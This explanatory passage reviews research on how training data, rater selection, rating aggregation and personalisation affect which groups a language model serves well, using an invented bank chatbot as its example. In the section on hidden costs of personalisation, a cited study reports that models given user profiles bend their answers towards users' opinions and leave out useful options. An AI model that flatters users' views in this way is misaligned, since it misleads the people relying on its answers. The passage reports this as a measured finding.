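There are good reasons to expect that training on more text from the group will help. A review, *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), concludes that performance gaps between languages rarely arise because some languages are harder to model. Longpre and colleagues ran 774 training experiments and found that models of English, French, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili improved at similar rates as model size and the amount of training text increased.

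Hindi and Swahili ran out of new text, however, and the models had to read the same text again. Longpre and colleagues estimate what repeated text is worth with this formula:

useful text = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

U is the amount of unique text, D is the total amount used in training, including repeats, and λ sets how quickly repeats lose their value. If λ were 1, training on all the text twice would be equivalent to having 1.63 times as much unique text, training on it four times would be equivalent to having 1.95 times as much, and no amount of repetition could reach 2 times.

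Text in another language can make up for some of the shortage. Earlier research cited by Bush and colleagues found that adding it can help a low-resource language as much as increasing that language's own text by a third. Longpre and colleagues scored pairs of languages on how much the second language helps or hurts the first, with zero meaning no effect. Pairs that share a script averaged −0.23 and other pairs −0.39, so languages typically interfered with each other, but less when they shared a script. Related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese helped each other, while Urdu and Pashto did badly with every partner. The researchers measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated most of the scores from other training results.

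A related language isn't always the best one to add to training text. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) added either English or Russian to a mixture of Slavic languages. The two helped about equally until the added language made up half the text. Beyond that, with little text left in the other languages, Russian was slightly better. Adding both worked best at every proportion.

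When the total amount of training text is fixed, adding text for one group also leaves less for others. Foroutan and colleagues found that, with a fixed total of 100 billion tokens, performance in other languages began to drop once English made up more than about 40% of the text. When they kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English on top, performance in those languages did not drop even when English reached 60%. Longpre and colleagues estimate that covering four times as many languages without losing performance requires a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total.

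Poor data can cancel the benefit. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) reports that 41 carefully labelled documents gave better results than 141 of mixed quality when training a model to work out which words in a Bengali text refer to the same person or thing. Adding English training data made the results worse. This is one task in one language, but the warning applies to dialects too. A developer who tried to serve speakers of African American English by adding song lyrics might teach the model a caricature of the dialect. The model also doesn't need to write in the dialect to understand it better, and a study that Deas and colleagues cite found that African American users preferred chatbots that reply in mainstream English.

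More data can improve a group's results without closing its gap, if everyone else improves as much. To test whether more data from the worst-served accent would narrow the gap in its voice assistant, the bank could train one copy of the speech recogniser on 100 extra hours from that accent and another on 100 extra hours from customers in general. It could then compare the two copies' gaps on speakers whose recordings neither copy was trained on.

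### Who rates, and which answers they see

For each set of human ratings, the auditor should ask who the raters were, which languages they read, how many answers each person judged, and who wrote those answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compares its own dataset, Community Alignment, with PRISM and with HH, which Anthropic released in 2022.

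| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Can researchers separate the ratings by rater? | No | Yes | Yes |

The average HH rater made nearly 1,500 comparisons, so a few people's tastes could influence a model that millions use, and nobody can check who those people were. Community Alignment's raters came from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and a subset of 2,215 raters is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people rated answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where people disagree about the same answers. But because the dataset covers only five countries, researchers can't use it to learn what people in Nigeria or Japan would choose.

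A varied group of raters can't express its preferences if all the answers are alike. Suppose someone writes to a chatbot about a bereavement, and all the answers the raters see are secular. A religious rater can choose the warmest or the shortest, but the developer won't learn from that choice that the rater wanted a mention of faith.

To find out how common this is, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries. People chose between four answers to everyday requests. One was a typical answer from Llama 3.3, and the researchers prepared the other three, one balanced and two leaning towards opposite values. One set of answers contrasted secular with traditional values, and another contrasted personal freedom with economic and physical security. People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their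 answers leaned towards secular values and personal freedom, and only 41% of people's scores fell within the range the models covered.

The true mismatch is probably smaller than the reported one, because the main analysis leaves out every case in which someone preferred the Llama answer, and so ignores much of the evidence that people like what chatbots already write. Each person also made only about seven choices on each contrast, so even people with identical values would get somewhat different scores by chance. Neither problem explains why the models' own answers were so similar. Only 15% of sets of four answers from the same model included a traditional one.

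Asking a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised that share to 60%. Zhang and colleagues then tested whether this variety helped with training, using three sets of answers to PRISM's prompts: independent answers from a single model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and deliberately varied answers from a single model. GPT-4o simulated a rater who always favoured one kind of value, such as traditional values. Training on either of the first two sets hardly moved a model towards that value. A model fine-tuned on the varied set gave answers that beat the original model's about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o also judged these comparisons, so the experiment shows that a model can learn the preference from varied answers, but not that people who hold the value would be happy with the result.

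### Training on different groups' ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of raters matters. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to judge answers to prompts about gender, most of them sensitive or provocative. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The answers came from a model without safety training, so that people would see some bad ones.

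People who saw the same answer gave different ratings in 85% of cases. Men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. The differences between groups come from a statistical model of ordered ratings, in which such percentages normally describe odds, so the 44% doesn't mean that Black participants' scores were 44% higher.

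The researchers then trained separate copies of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from each group and had GPT-4o-mini score the new answers.

| Ratings used for training | Quality scored | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's instead of men's | Toxicity | 3.5 points lower |
| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 4.9 points higher |
| White instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness | 4.6 points higher |

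The experiment shows that the choice of raters changes a model's behaviour, even when the prompts and answers stay the same. It doesn't show that women, liberals and white people are better raters, because the experiment used GPT-4o-mini to judge emotional awareness, and that model's standard may be closer to theirs. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but that doesn't rule out a bias of a few points. The fairest test would have Black and conservative participants judge the models trained on their own ratings.

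The form of the ratings mattered more. Training on five-point ratings lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three-point ratings and 0.198 for yes-or-no ratings. The yes-or-no version left out neutral ratings, so it may have done worse partly because it had less data. With the five-point scale, the result also depended on how the researchers handled disagreements about an answer.

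| Treatment of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Use the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Use the first person's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only answers on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Averaging the ratings did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though keeping them all gave the models about three times as many examples. The number of examples therefore probably doesn't explain why using the majority's rating did worse. A more likely reason is that it discards the objections of people who were outvoted. If two people find an answer harmless and a third finds it very toxic, the third person's rating still affects the average but has no effect on the majority's rating.

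## Checking how conflicting ratings were combined

A developer can recruit raters in the right proportions and still train a model that doesn't reflect some raters' preferences. When people disagree, the usual reward model turns their votes into a single score for each answer. That score depends much more on how many people prefer the answer than on how strongly they prefer it.

### What one reward model learns from two groups

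The formula given earlier for turning scores into predicted votes is called the Bradley–Terry model. It can also describe a single person's choices if we replace each answer's score with the value that person places on it. Someone who values A 2 units more than the other answer then chooses A 1 / (1 + e^−2), or 88%, of the time.

Suppose the bank asks customers to compare two explanations of an overdraft fee. Answer A is a two-sentence summary, and answer B explains the fee step by step. For 60% of customers, A is better by 2 units. The other 40% can't follow the summary, and for them B is better by 4 units.

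| Customers | Value of A minus value of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| First group (60%) | +2 | 88.1% |
| Second group (40%) | −4 | 1.8% |
| Everyone | −0.4 | 53.6% |

The pooled votes favour A by about 54% to 46%, so the reward model scores A higher by ln(0.536 / 0.464), or 0.14. But B is better on average, by 0.4 units. The votes don't reflect this because the probability of choosing an option levels off as the preference for it gets stronger. Someone who prefers B by 4 units already chooses it 98% of the time, so a stronger preference would add almost no votes. Even if B were better by 40 units for the second group, A would still win with 52.8% of the votes.

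Later training can turn this small lead into a large one. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of giving answer A by e^(k × lead), where k is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. A model that started at 50/50 would give A 81% of the time with k = 10, and 99% with k = 30. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), some developers also replace split votes with the majority's choice before training, which makes a 54% preference look unanimous.

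*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Their ratings train the chatbot to leave the grants out. This slightly improves the answers for most users, but some of the others may never learn that they can afford college.

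### Whether values can be compared between people

The claim that B is better on average assumes that a unit of value means the same for everyone. The Bradley–Terry model measures value by how consistently a person chooses, which may not reflect how much the choice matters to them. For example, someone who barely cares about emoji may still reject them every time.

Without that assumption, the average has no meaning. If an auditor halved the second group's values, B would be better for them by 2 units and the average would favour A by 0.4. There would also be no fact about which group is worse off. The auditor could still count how many people prefer each answer, and object if the model chose an answer that everyone liked less than another.

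Asking for scores from 0 to 100 doesn't solve the problem, because people use the scale differently. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) adjusted a reward model's predictions to each PRISM rater's use of the scale, and the typical error fell from 25.5 points to 23.3. Demographic traits can't replace this adjustment. Of the six that Raj tested, only gender had a significant effect, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in raters' baseline scores. Even a perfect adjustment wouldn't show whether a person who gives extreme scores has strong feelings or just tends to use the ends of the scale.

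A bank would be too strict if it rejected all comparisons between people. A customer who misunderstands a fee and pays it again has lost more than one who had to read four extra sentences. Evidence such as money lost or tasks left unfinished is a better basis for comparing the groups than their votes.

### What social choice theory proves

Social choice theory is the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision. One of its results is that pooling comparisons amounts to holding an election by Borda count. An answer's Borda score is its average chance of beating another answer drawn at random. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda scores, provided it has unlimited data and can give each answer any score.

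If the model predicts that an answer wins less often than it does, raising that answer's reward improves the fit. At the best fit, the predicted and actual win rates are therefore equal for every answer. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking the answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate.

Borda counting has a known weakness. Suppose the bank adds answer C, a clumsier version of B. The first group ranks the answers A, B, C, and the second ranks them B, C, A. To keep the sums simple, suppose everyone now always votes for the answer they rank higher.

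| Answer | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

B now wins, although A beats both other answers head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also describes this failure. Nobody changed their mind about A and B. The bank only added a near-copy of B, and language models often produce near-copies. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy, by Procaccia and others, that gives less weight to answers resembling many others, although someone still has to decide how to measure resemblance. In this example the minority gets its favourite answer. Borda counting favours answers that few people rank low, so pooling doesn't always side with the majority.

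Other results concern how much value a developer can lose by learning only from comparisons. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, put everyone's values on a scale from 0 to 1, which assumes that values are comparable, and define

distortion = highest achievable average value / average value achieved

β measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. With β = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time. Suppose 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while 80% value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. Every answer, including the special one, then wins about half its comparisons, so the votes don't show which answer is special. But its average value is 0.20, while that of each other answer is 0.08. If there are many answers, a developer will almost certainly pick one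 of the others, and the average value will be lower by a factor of 2.5.

For large β, the worst-case loss is about β/2, and no method can guarantee a smaller one if each person makes only one comparison. Standard reward learning can lose a factor of about β, and its loss can grow exponentially with β when training also has to keep the model close to its starting point, as it usually does. Gölz and colleagues built these cases to be as bad as possible, so typical losses may be much smaller.

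A second comparison from each person can help a lot, because with only one each, a population split evenly between two strong preferences looks the same as one in which nobody has a preference. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of rater and how common each type is. This requires a dataset that records which ratings came from the same person, as PRISM does and HH doesn't.

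No single reward can fit groups that want different things. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved for a simplified reward model that its error for a group is at least proportional to

distinctiveness of the group's preferences × (1 − group's share of the ratings)

Collecting more ratings in the same proportions doesn't reduce this error. Ge and others proved in 2024 that when a reward model can't score every answer independently, it can even give the lower score to an answer that every rater prefers.

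Groups of equal size can also get unequal results. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20, which preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. A single reward model trained on everyone's ratings matched one group's choices 56% of the time and the other two groups' 40% and 41%. Using separate models for clusters of similar raters raised these figures to between 64% and 73%. The test had only about 80 comparisons per group, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

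### Comparing the ways to combine ratings

The overdraft example shows how much the result depends on the rule for combining ratings. In the table, each group's less preferred answer counts as 0, and the chatbot can randomly give A to some customers and B to others.

| Rule | How often customers get A | Value to first group | Value to second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool the votes | 100% | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
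| Highest average value | 0% | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Worst-off group first | 67% | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Match the votes | 54% | 1.07 | 1.86 | 1.39 |

To maximise average value, the developer trains a reward model for each group, multiplies each group's rewards by its share of the population and adds the results. This counts the second group's strong preference in full, but the first group, which is the majority, never gets the answer it wants.

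A developer who puts the worst-off group first also starts with a reward model for each group. If nobody has labelled the groups, Chakraborty and colleagues assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrain each model on its assigned raters, and repeat until the assignments settle. At each step of training the language model, the developer finds the group with the lowest average reward and moves the model towards that group's preferences. The result depends on where each group's reward scale starts. If the first group were fairly happy with either answer, valuing B at 5 and A at 7, everyone would get B.

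Chakraborty and colleagues tested it on three pairs of groups with opposite tastes, using GPT-4 to simulate the raters and judge the results. The table shows how often each group preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Pair | Group | Pooled, 10:1 raters | Pooled, 1:1 raters | Worst-off group first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Majority | 55.1% | 56.0% | 57.5% |
| 1 | Minority | 45.1% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
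| 2 | Majority | 54.0% | 53.7% | 54.5% |
| 2 | Minority | 46.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| 3 | Majority | 56.0% | 55.9% | 57.8% |
| 3 | Minority | 45.0% | 52.6% | 55.6% |

With the worst-off method, the minority gained 10 to 15 points over pooling at 10 majority raters to 1 minority rater, and the majority lost nothing. But the worst-off method seems to have had equal numbers of raters from both groups, and the minority gained only 2 to 8 points over pooling with equal numbers. There were just 50 test prompts, so the smaller differences may be noise. The majority lost slightly in some other comparisons, by up to about 1 point against pooling at 2 to 1.

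The method works less well when the minority is small, because the reward model then has few of the minority's ratings to learn from. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, trained small models to write film reviews for a simulated majority that wanted brevity and a minority that mainly wanted a positive tone. Worst-off training based on the true preferences would have given the minority a score of 0.81. With learned rewards, the score was 0.67 when the minority supplied 20% of the ratings and 0.59 when it supplied 1%.

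Their remedy is to learn what the groups have in common from everyone's ratings, and to use each group's own ratings only to decide how much each common trait matters to it. This raised the minority's score to 0.73 when it supplied 20% of the ratings and to 0.69 when it supplied 1%. On maths explanations, the method helped when the minority's share was 10% or less, but did worse than separate reward models at 15% and 20%. *PAFO* (2026) reuses the majority's data more simply, by training on all the ratings first and then continuing to train a copy on each minority's ratings.

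Always training for the worst-off group isn't necessarily best for that group. In *APPA*'s (2026) experiments, this gave groups fairly equal scores, but the lowest-scoring group scored higher when training adjusted the groups' weights as it went along.

The developer trains a set of reward models so that the share that score A above B equals the share of raters who prefer A. Shapira, Xiong and Singh call this pairwise calibration in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*. It doesn't require group labels or rater identities. Each reward model produces its own version of the chatbot, and the system can pick one at random or show several answers. Picking at random would be a poor choice for the bank, since customers who can't follow the summary would still get it 54% of the time. Showing the summary with a button for the full steps would suit both groups.

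Nash learning uses a different mixture of answers, one that on average wins at least half its comparisons against any other mixture. If a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A, the model gives each of the three answers some of the time. But if one answer beats every other, as A does in the overdraft example, the model always gives that answer. Nash learning has the best possible guarantee in Gölz and colleagues' analysis, but that guarantee covers average value, so it doesn't protect the second group.

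### Collecting more ratings where they are needed

Instead of changing how it combines ratings, a developer can change whose ratings it collects. Ding and colleagues, whose welfare formula appeared earlier, use several other models to estimate where a language model's guesses about people's preferences are likely to be wrong. The developer then asks people about the comparisons with the highest

priority ≈ expected error × w_i × (U_i + ε)^(ρ − 1)

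The last two factors come from that formula. They favour people the developer considers important and, when ρ is below 1, people whose preferences the data represents poorly.

Doubling the importance of a randomly chosen 10% of people raised the accuracy score of their training data by 9 to 10 points, and they received over a third of the questions. When the method also favoured poorly represented people, the chosen group's gain fell to about 4 points, and the average for everyone fell by only 0.11 to 0.20 points. These priorities had much less effect on models trained on the data. In the two datasets where the researchers varied them, each measure of how well the model predicted preferences changed by at most 0.13 points. Choosing comparisons by this method instead of at random improved the same measures by at least 0.37 points.

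The trained models in these experiments also received a profile of each person, so they could learn different preferences for different people. If a developer pools the ratings instead, extra ratings from a group count as extra votes. With equal numbers of raters from the two overdraft groups, A's share of the votes would fall from 54% to 45%, and B would win. The developer may want that result. But if the extra ratings were only meant to make the minority's preferences clearer, the developer should weight that group's ratings down to match its share of customers.

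### Scoring the reward model on each group's ratings

An auditor can check for a neglected group without knowing how the developer combined the ratings. The auditor takes ratings that weren't used to train the reward model and measures, for each group, how often the model gives the higher score to the answer the person chose. This doesn't require comparing values between people.

Chakraborty and colleagues did this for pooled reward models trained on different mixtures of two simulated groups. The last column shows the single overall figure, calculated for a developer who tests on raters split 10 to 1.

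| Majority to minority raters in training | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Overall, with 10:1 test raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 67.1% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 70.6% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 69.9% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

A developer who chose by the overall figure would reject the only reward model that works for the minority. The other three are less accurate than a coin toss for that group, so training on them would tend to push the language model away from what the group wants.

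To run the test, the auditor should:

1. Hold back all the ratings from some people in each group, so that the reward model can't benefit from having seen the same person's other choices.
2. Calculate the accuracy for each person and average it within each group, so that a few prolific raters don't dominate.
3. Estimate the best accuracy possible for each group, for example from how often its members agree about the same pair of answers.
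4. Repeat the calculation on pairs where most of the group disagrees with most other raters.

The third step matters because disagreement among a group's members can by itself make accuracy low. In the overdraft example, the pooled model agrees with 88% of the first group's choices, which is the best any fixed ranking could do. It agrees with 2% of the second group's choices, although a fixed ranking could agree with as many as 98%.

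The fourth step finds conflicts that easy pairs would hide. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) does something similar with PRISM, scoring reward models on all of a country's ratings and again on those that contradict a global model. The second set contains only pairs the global model gets wrong, so it is useful only for judging other models. A country's reward model that does well on the second set but badly on the full set has probably learned the country's unusual preferences at the expense of its ordinary ones.

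The bank can't run this test on a reward model that its supplier keeps private, but it can ask the supplier for the results by group. It should also have customers from each group compare the finished chatbot's answers, because an accurate reward model doesn't guarantee a good chatbot. Raj cites a study of personalised preferences in which reward models' accuracy was only weakly correlated with how well the resulting language models performed (correlations of 0.08 to 0.31).

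## Testing whether personalisation closes the gap

When some customers want a two-sentence summary of an overdraft fee and others need every step, any single answer will disappoint somebody. Personalisation avoids this by giving them different answers, but it doesn't necessarily help the customers the generic chatbot serves worst, because a system can learn common preferences more easily than rare ones.

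### From stated profiles to learned tastes

The simplest method puts a description of the user before each request. The user can write it ("explain things step by step"), or the developer can compile it from an account form. Either way, the user can read the description and correct it.

A chatbot with memory saves summaries of earlier conversations and adds them to later requests. If there are too many, it searches for the few most similar to the new request and adds only those. The customer doesn't have to fill anything in, but the system has to guess what they want from what they said before.

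The most complex methods learn from ratings. A separate reward model for every customer would need far more ratings than most people will give. *LoRe* (2025) and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) instead learn a few basic tastes from everyone's ratings, then estimate how much of each taste a person has. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, write the score that user u gives to answer y to request x as

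r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u

Here e(x, y) is the list of numbers a language model uses to represent the request and the answer. V is a table of numbers, the same for everyone, that turns this list into a few scores. w_u contains the weight user u gives each score.

Suppose V scores each answer for brevity and thoroughness. The summary of the overdraft fee scores 3 for brevity and 1 for thoroughness, and the step-by-step explanation scores 1 and 3. For a customer who gives brevity a weight of 0.8 and thoroughness 0.2, the summary's weighted total is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 and the explanation's is 1.4. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this customer should choose the summary 77% of the time, and a customer with the opposite weights should choose it 23% of the time. Real scores rarely have such clear meanings, because many versions of V fit the same ratings equally well.

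For a new customer, the developer keeps V fixed and estimates only the weights. In the reward factorisation method, the customer compares the answers for which the method's predictions are least certain. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes a newer method that estimates the weights from a small set of ratings without further training.

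### Comparing the gain for every group

To test any of these methods, the auditor gives the same people the same tasks with a generic and a personalised version of the chatbot, and calculates for each group

gain = personalised result − generic result

In this invented example, the results are satisfaction rates.

| Customers | Share of customers | Generic | Personalised | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
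| Majority | 80% | 75% | 80% | +5 points |
| Minority | 20% | 60% | 59% | −1 point |
| Everyone | 100% | 72% | 75.8% | +3.8 points |

The average rose, but the gap between the groups also grew, from 15 points to 21. The minority's one-point loss might be due to chance. If the two versions get different results on 10% of the minority's requests, the auditor needs to test about 3,800 requests from the minority to bring the margin of error down to one point. A few hundred would be enough to show that the minority didn't gain five points as the majority did.

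The auditor should test two more versions. A personalised chatbot has often had extra training on people's ratings, which might improve it for everyone, so one version should be trained on the same ratings without information about who gave each one. The other version should use a stranger's profile for each customer. If customers are just as happy with that version, the gain didn't come from using their own profiles.

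In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the first of these comparisons. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots for PRISM two years earlier. Each person talked to four versions of Meta's Llama side by side, without knowing which was which.

| Version | Share of first choices after one reply | Rating out of 100, compared with generic |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 22.0% | |
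| Given a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings together | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Trained to distinguish between users | 31.8% | +5.8 |

About three quarters of the best version's gain came from training on everyone's ratings, and only about 1.5 points came from tailoring answers to the individual. The version with a description did worse than no personalisation, largely because its replies were shorter. Kirk and colleagues used fairly small models and expect descriptions to work better in the strongest models. The results are averages over a sample that leans towards white, Western and English-speaking people, so they don't show who gained.

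*Beyond a Global Norm* (Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues, 2026) used swapped profiles and tested seven ways of adjusting a model to each PRISM user's apparent dislike of insults, threats and other toxic language. The method with the best average result brought answers 47% closer to the target. But it was barely better than chance at reducing the kinds of language each user disliked most, so it mainly made the answers milder for everyone. Another method, which rewrote the user's request, made the match worse for mixed-race users. Group sizes varied, and the researchers inferred people's dislikes from automatic toxicity scores, so the differences between groups are uncertain.

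### Whether minorities gain at no cost to others

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that personalisation is a "genuine Pareto improvement", meaning that some people gain and nobody loses. A generic chatbot already suits people with common tastes fairly well, so people with unusual tastes have the most to gain from one that adapts. The adaptive chatbot can still give everyone else the answers they like.

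This is a good argument that personalisation can leave nobody worse off, since a personalised system can always fall back on the generic answer. Whether a real system achieves this depends on how well it learns. Gârbacea cites average gains of 15% to 30% on a benchmark, but some people could still be worse off.

*PAFO* tested the claim by group on two datasets. In Personal-LLM, the minority is the 15% of users with the least common preferences. In DSP, each user has one of five types of preference, and the minority is made up of users with the three rarest types, each held by 5% of users. The table shows how often each reward model correctly predicted which of two answers a user preferred.

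| Reward model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not personalised | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

The first two personalised models, GPO and VPL, learn a compact representation of each user's tastes. With GPO, the majority in Personal-LLM gained 0.9 points and the minority lost 22.7. This is much the same pattern as the chatbot in the invented example, but with a far larger loss for the minority. P-RLHF, which Kirk and colleagues also used, learns a short code for each user. Its results support Gârbacea, because the minority gained 14 points on one dataset and 38 on the other, while the majority lost at most 0.4. Even so, the Personal-LLM minority was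 19 points behind the majority.

A personalised model can fit rare tastes poorly because training reduces the total error over all ratings, most of which come from people with common tastes. PAFO starts with a specialist model for each group, then trains a single model to imitate the right specialist on every comparison, so the developer needs group labels during training but not when customers use the system. The specialist for the Personal-LLM minority predicted 86.7% of that group's choices, but only 74.5% of the majority's. For the minority, the single model kept about 29% of the specialist's advantage over P-RLHF. It also did better than P-RLHF for the majority.

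Personal-LLM and DSP both use simulated users. Other reward models supplied the preferences in Personal-LLM, and the researchers assigned each DSP user a type. The results show how the methods behave when preferences clearly conflict, but not how often real customers' preferences conflict.

### Why P-GenRM found almost no difference

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with real ratings in *P-GenRM*. Their reward model, P-GenRM, first writes a description of what the user seems to want and a matching scoring guide, then scores the answers. On PRISM it predicted 65.32% of choices correctly. The researchers also sorted the data into clusters of similar preferences and averaged the accuracy across clusters, so that small clusters counted as much as large ones. This average was 65.21%, and it would have been clearly lower if P-GenRM had been much less accurate on the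 small clusters.

Accuracy in individual clusters ranged from 58% to 75%, but that is no more variation than chance would produce. The median cluster had 105 comparisons, so sampling noise alone would give a spread of about √(0.65 × 0.35 / 105), or 4.7 points. The actual spread was 4.0 points.

One reason for the disagreement with PAFO is that cluster size doesn't reliably show how rare a user's preferences are. P-GenRM forms its clusters from its own descriptions of what users want. If it describes someone with unusual tastes wrongly, it may put them in a large cluster that fits the wrong description, and that cluster's average will hide its mistakes. Users in a small cluster may also want the same answers as everyone else, but for different reasons.

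A bigger reason is probably how much the users disagree. Eldagla and colleagues compared predictions based on a person's own weights with predictions based on a stranger's. A person's own weights did 40 percentage points better among synthetic users with conflicting tastes, but no better on PRISM and Community Alignment. If nearly everyone's choices follow the same taste, a model that learns it will predict most people about equally well.

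PRISM might have too few ratings per person for the method to find individual tastes. To check this, the researchers planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data, and accuracy on new comparisons rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore find a strong preference with that many ratings, but it could miss weaker ones or ones that don't fit its formula.

An average over all users could also hide a few people with very unusual tastes. To look for them in Community Alignment, an auditor could rank raters by how often they disagree with others, then compare how much personalisation helps those who disagree most and least. The average gain is small. On PRISM, an ordinary reward model trained on everyone's ratings predicted 63.3% of choices, two percentage points less than P-GenRM.

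### What a profile does to the answers

Personalisation can also make answers worse. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with no information about the user, with a profile, with excerpts from earlier conversations, and with both. The profile listed ten attributes, including age, job, health and preferences. The table shows average scores across the models, where 100 is best.

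| Measure | No information | Profile | Earlier conversations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out irrelevant personal details | 100 | 51 | 95 | 54 |
| Includes the options useful to this user | 81 | 43 | 55 | 40 |
| Doesn't bend towards the user's opinions | 87 | 31 | 67 | 25 |

Profiles did more harm than earlier conversations on all three measures. They also lowered accuracy by up to 4.3 percentage points on questions about maths, common sense and general knowledge, whose correct answers don't depend on who is asking. When the researchers reversed the preference in a profile, 94.8% of the biased answers they checked also reversed.

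The missing options matter most for comparing groups, because which ones were missing depended on the user's age, gender and physical health, among other things. A customer who asks a bank's chatbot about saving for retirement, for example, has no way to notice that it left out an account they have never heard of.

In defence of personalisation, the customer may want a short list. The researchers built their list of useful options from about 20 that the models had suggested to various users, so an answer that recommended only the best three would score badly. People's own ratings of usefulness didn't fall in proportion to the measured changes. The researchers also designed the test to provoke these faults. Every profile was complete, and the earlier conversations resembled the question without helping to answer it, so personalisation probably causes fewer problems in everyday use.

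As a simple remedy, Wang and colleagues had the model decide whether it needed the personal information before answering. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had both a profile and earlier conversations, this raised its score for leaving out irrelevant details from 15.6 to 91.0, but its score for including useful options only from 30.6 to 38.9. The bank could therefore keep personal details out of the wording fairly easily, but it should test separately for missing options. Gârbacea accepts that personalisation can trap or manipulate users, and proposes limits that no profile can override. Such limits can stop dangerous advice, but they won't make the model mention a savings account it has left out.

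### Separating personalisation from repeated use

People's opinion of a chatbot also changes as they get used to it. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, measured this in a randomised trial. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking a chatbot for advice about their relationships. For one group, the chatbot had no information about them. For another, it had summaries of the previous days' conversations, and for a third, it had a summary of a survey they had filled in beforehand.

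Over the five days, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and rated it more competent and useful. Personalisation had no detectable effect on any of these increases. If the bank switched on memory for every customer and compared satisfaction before and after, it could easily mistake an improvement that came from practice for an effect of memory.

The number of personal details people revealed rose by about 0.16 per session with the ordinary chatbot and 0.25 with the one that had a memory. People who used either of these chatbots became less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice, while those whose chatbot had the survey summary did not. The difference was statistically clear only for experts.

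After the first session, people with either personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice than people with the generic one. Knowledge of the user can't explain this for the chatbot with a memory, because its memory was empty on the first day. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its instructions about how to personalise may have caused the difference. An auditor should therefore keep the generic version's instructions as similar as possible to the personalised version's.

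The trial covered one kind of advice for five days, so it can't rule out benefits in other uses or over a longer period. It also compared the three chatbots rather than different kinds of user, so an average effect of zero could combine gains for some people with losses for others.

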